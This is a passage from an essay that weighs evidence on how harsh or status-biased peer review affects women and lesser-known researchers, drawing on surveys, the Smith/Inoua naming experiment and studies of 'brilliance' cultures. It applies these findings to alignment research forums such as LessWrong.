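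The survey is weak evidence for this because people chose whether to take part. Silbiger and Stubler recruited them through social media, scientific mailing lists and emails to colleagues, so researchers with a bad review to report had more reason to answer. That could create a difference between groups where none exists.

Suppose hostile reviews have shaken the confidence of half of 100 men and half of 100 women. If ten of the shaken men and ten of the other men answer a survey, it gives the correct figure of 50 per cent. If 20 of the shaken women answer, perhaps because a colleague passed the survey on to a support group, but only ten of the other women do, the survey gives a figure of 67 per cent for women.

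The survey also relies on people's own accounts of how reviews affected them. An author whose output fell after a savage report may blame the report when the cause was a weak project that the referee was right to reject. People who left science after a hostile review are less likely to have been on the mailing lists, so the survey may understate the worst harm for every group.

Journals already hold the records for a much better test. Among authors whose papers were rejected for similar technical reasons, an editor could compare how many submitted another paper within two years after a courteous report and how many did after a contemptuous one. This would come close to isolating the effect of tone, which the studies of rejected grant applicants could not do.

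### The same paper under different names

Women and men never present exactly the same work, which makes their treatment in seminars hard to compare. Jürgen Huber and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck avoided this problem by sending reviewers a single economics paper under different names. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42. According to *Pandora's Box*, the group emailed 3,300 researchers to ask them to review it. One version listed only Smith as the author, another listed only Inoua, and the third listed nobody.

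The author's name affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5 per cent agreed, compared with 30.7 per cent of those who saw no name and 28.5 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. These are presumably shares of the people who replied, since the 821 who agreed are only a quarter of 3,300. An unknown author may therefore struggle to get any expert criticism, which is a different problem from getting too much.

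People who agree to review a paper because its author is famous may be disposed to like it, so comparing the three groups' verdicts directly would have been misleading. Huber and colleagues therefore took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave each of them one of the three versions. The version under Smith's name got the highest marks.

This is the best evidence for the complaint's claim about well-connected people. The text was identical, so neither the quality of the work nor the author's tolerance of criticism can explain the difference in marks. An unknown author would have had to write a better paper to do as well as Smith. If poor reviews discourage people, unknown researchers will give up more often than famous ones whose submitted work is no better.

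Judging work by its author's name is a poor way to find able newcomers, because they have no record and a reviewer who relies on names will learn little from what they submit. It may be sensible for a busy reader deciding what to read. A defender of the reviewers could also say that they can't check everything, and that work by a laureate with Smith's record is more likely to be sound than work by a stranger.

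Smith is also an extreme case, since few researchers in any field are as prominent. Prominence is not quite the same as being well connected, either. In 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin reported an experiment with more ordinary differences in status, using real submissions to a computer science conference. Some reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and others could not. Those who could see the names were more favourable to papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies.

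The effect may be weaker where the cue is weaker. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* covers reviews of abstracts and reports only weak evidence that prestigious countries and universities had an advantage. A reviewer learns much less about an author from a university's name than from a Nobel prize.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* distinguishes people who have published little anywhere from experienced researchers who are new to a particular journal or conference. It hypothesizes that the experienced researchers may also suffer when referees know who they are, because these researchers are less familiar with the theories and methods used there. The economist in Hadfield-Menell's story would belong to this second group, since LessWrong's readers may not have known his record in economics or thought it relevant.

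None of these experiments involved alignment posts, but alignment forums have the conditions for a similar effect. LessWrong readers can see a post's username and its author's karma, so they usually know whether the author is an established member. In the dispute over CIRL, Habryka defended taking what he knew about an author into account when reading a paper. An author who knows established researchers can also ask them for comments on a draft and fix the worst mistakes privately, while an author without such contacts learns of the same mistakes in public. The connected author's post would then be better when it appeared, so the difference would look like one of ability. And because men heavily outnumber women in alignment, a woman who posts there can expect less of the friendly questioning that female economists get from other women. A forum could test the effect of names by hiding them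 on a random half of first posts for a week and comparing the replies.

### Brilliance and combative cultures

Some fields may put people off before they have received any criticism. In 2015, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues reported that women earned a smaller share of doctorates in fields whose academics believed that success required innate brilliance. A woman who has grown up with the stereotype that brilliant people are men might expect to be less welcome in such a field. But the study compared whole fields at one time, so it can't show whether the belief or the shortage of women came first. A field that is mostly male for other reasons might come to value brilliance because its members like to think they have it.

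Harsh criticism could link the belief that talent is innate to the shortage of women. Researchers who hold this belief may treat a public mistake as evidence that someone lacks talent, and a seminar as a contest over who is clever. In 2022, Andrea Vial and colleagues found that people who thought a field or organisation prized brilliance tended to expect ruthless competition there, and that this tendency was stronger among women. Those who expected such competition were less interested in joining and less confident that they would belong.

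Vial and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is the strongest evidence that the culture itself matters. When they made an organisation that prized brilliance seem less combative, the gap between men's and women's interest in it disappeared. So the expectation of combat can cause women to be less interested. But the participants were reacting to a description, and it is much easier to turn down an imaginary organisation than to leave a real field after years of training, so the experiment is more relevant to people who never post than to those who quit.

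The evidence from real departments is only a correlation. Leah Boustan and Andrew Langan interviewed members of leading economics departments and, according to Dupas and colleagues, found that the departments where women did relatively well also had less aggressive and more constructive seminars. Gentler seminars may have helped the women, having several senior women may have made the seminars gentler, or a good head of department may have done both.

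Alignment researchers overestimate how much their colleagues value intelligence. Newcomers who do the same may expect a contest of intelligence that most people in the field don't want. Whether this expectation keeps anyone away is unknown.

Economics may yet provide a better test. By 2022, several leading departments had adopted new seminar rules, such as banning questions in the first ten minutes, requiring people to raise a hand before speaking, or appointing a moderator. Researchers could compare how many of these departments' doctoral students, men and women, stayed in research before and after the change, using departments that made no such change as a control.
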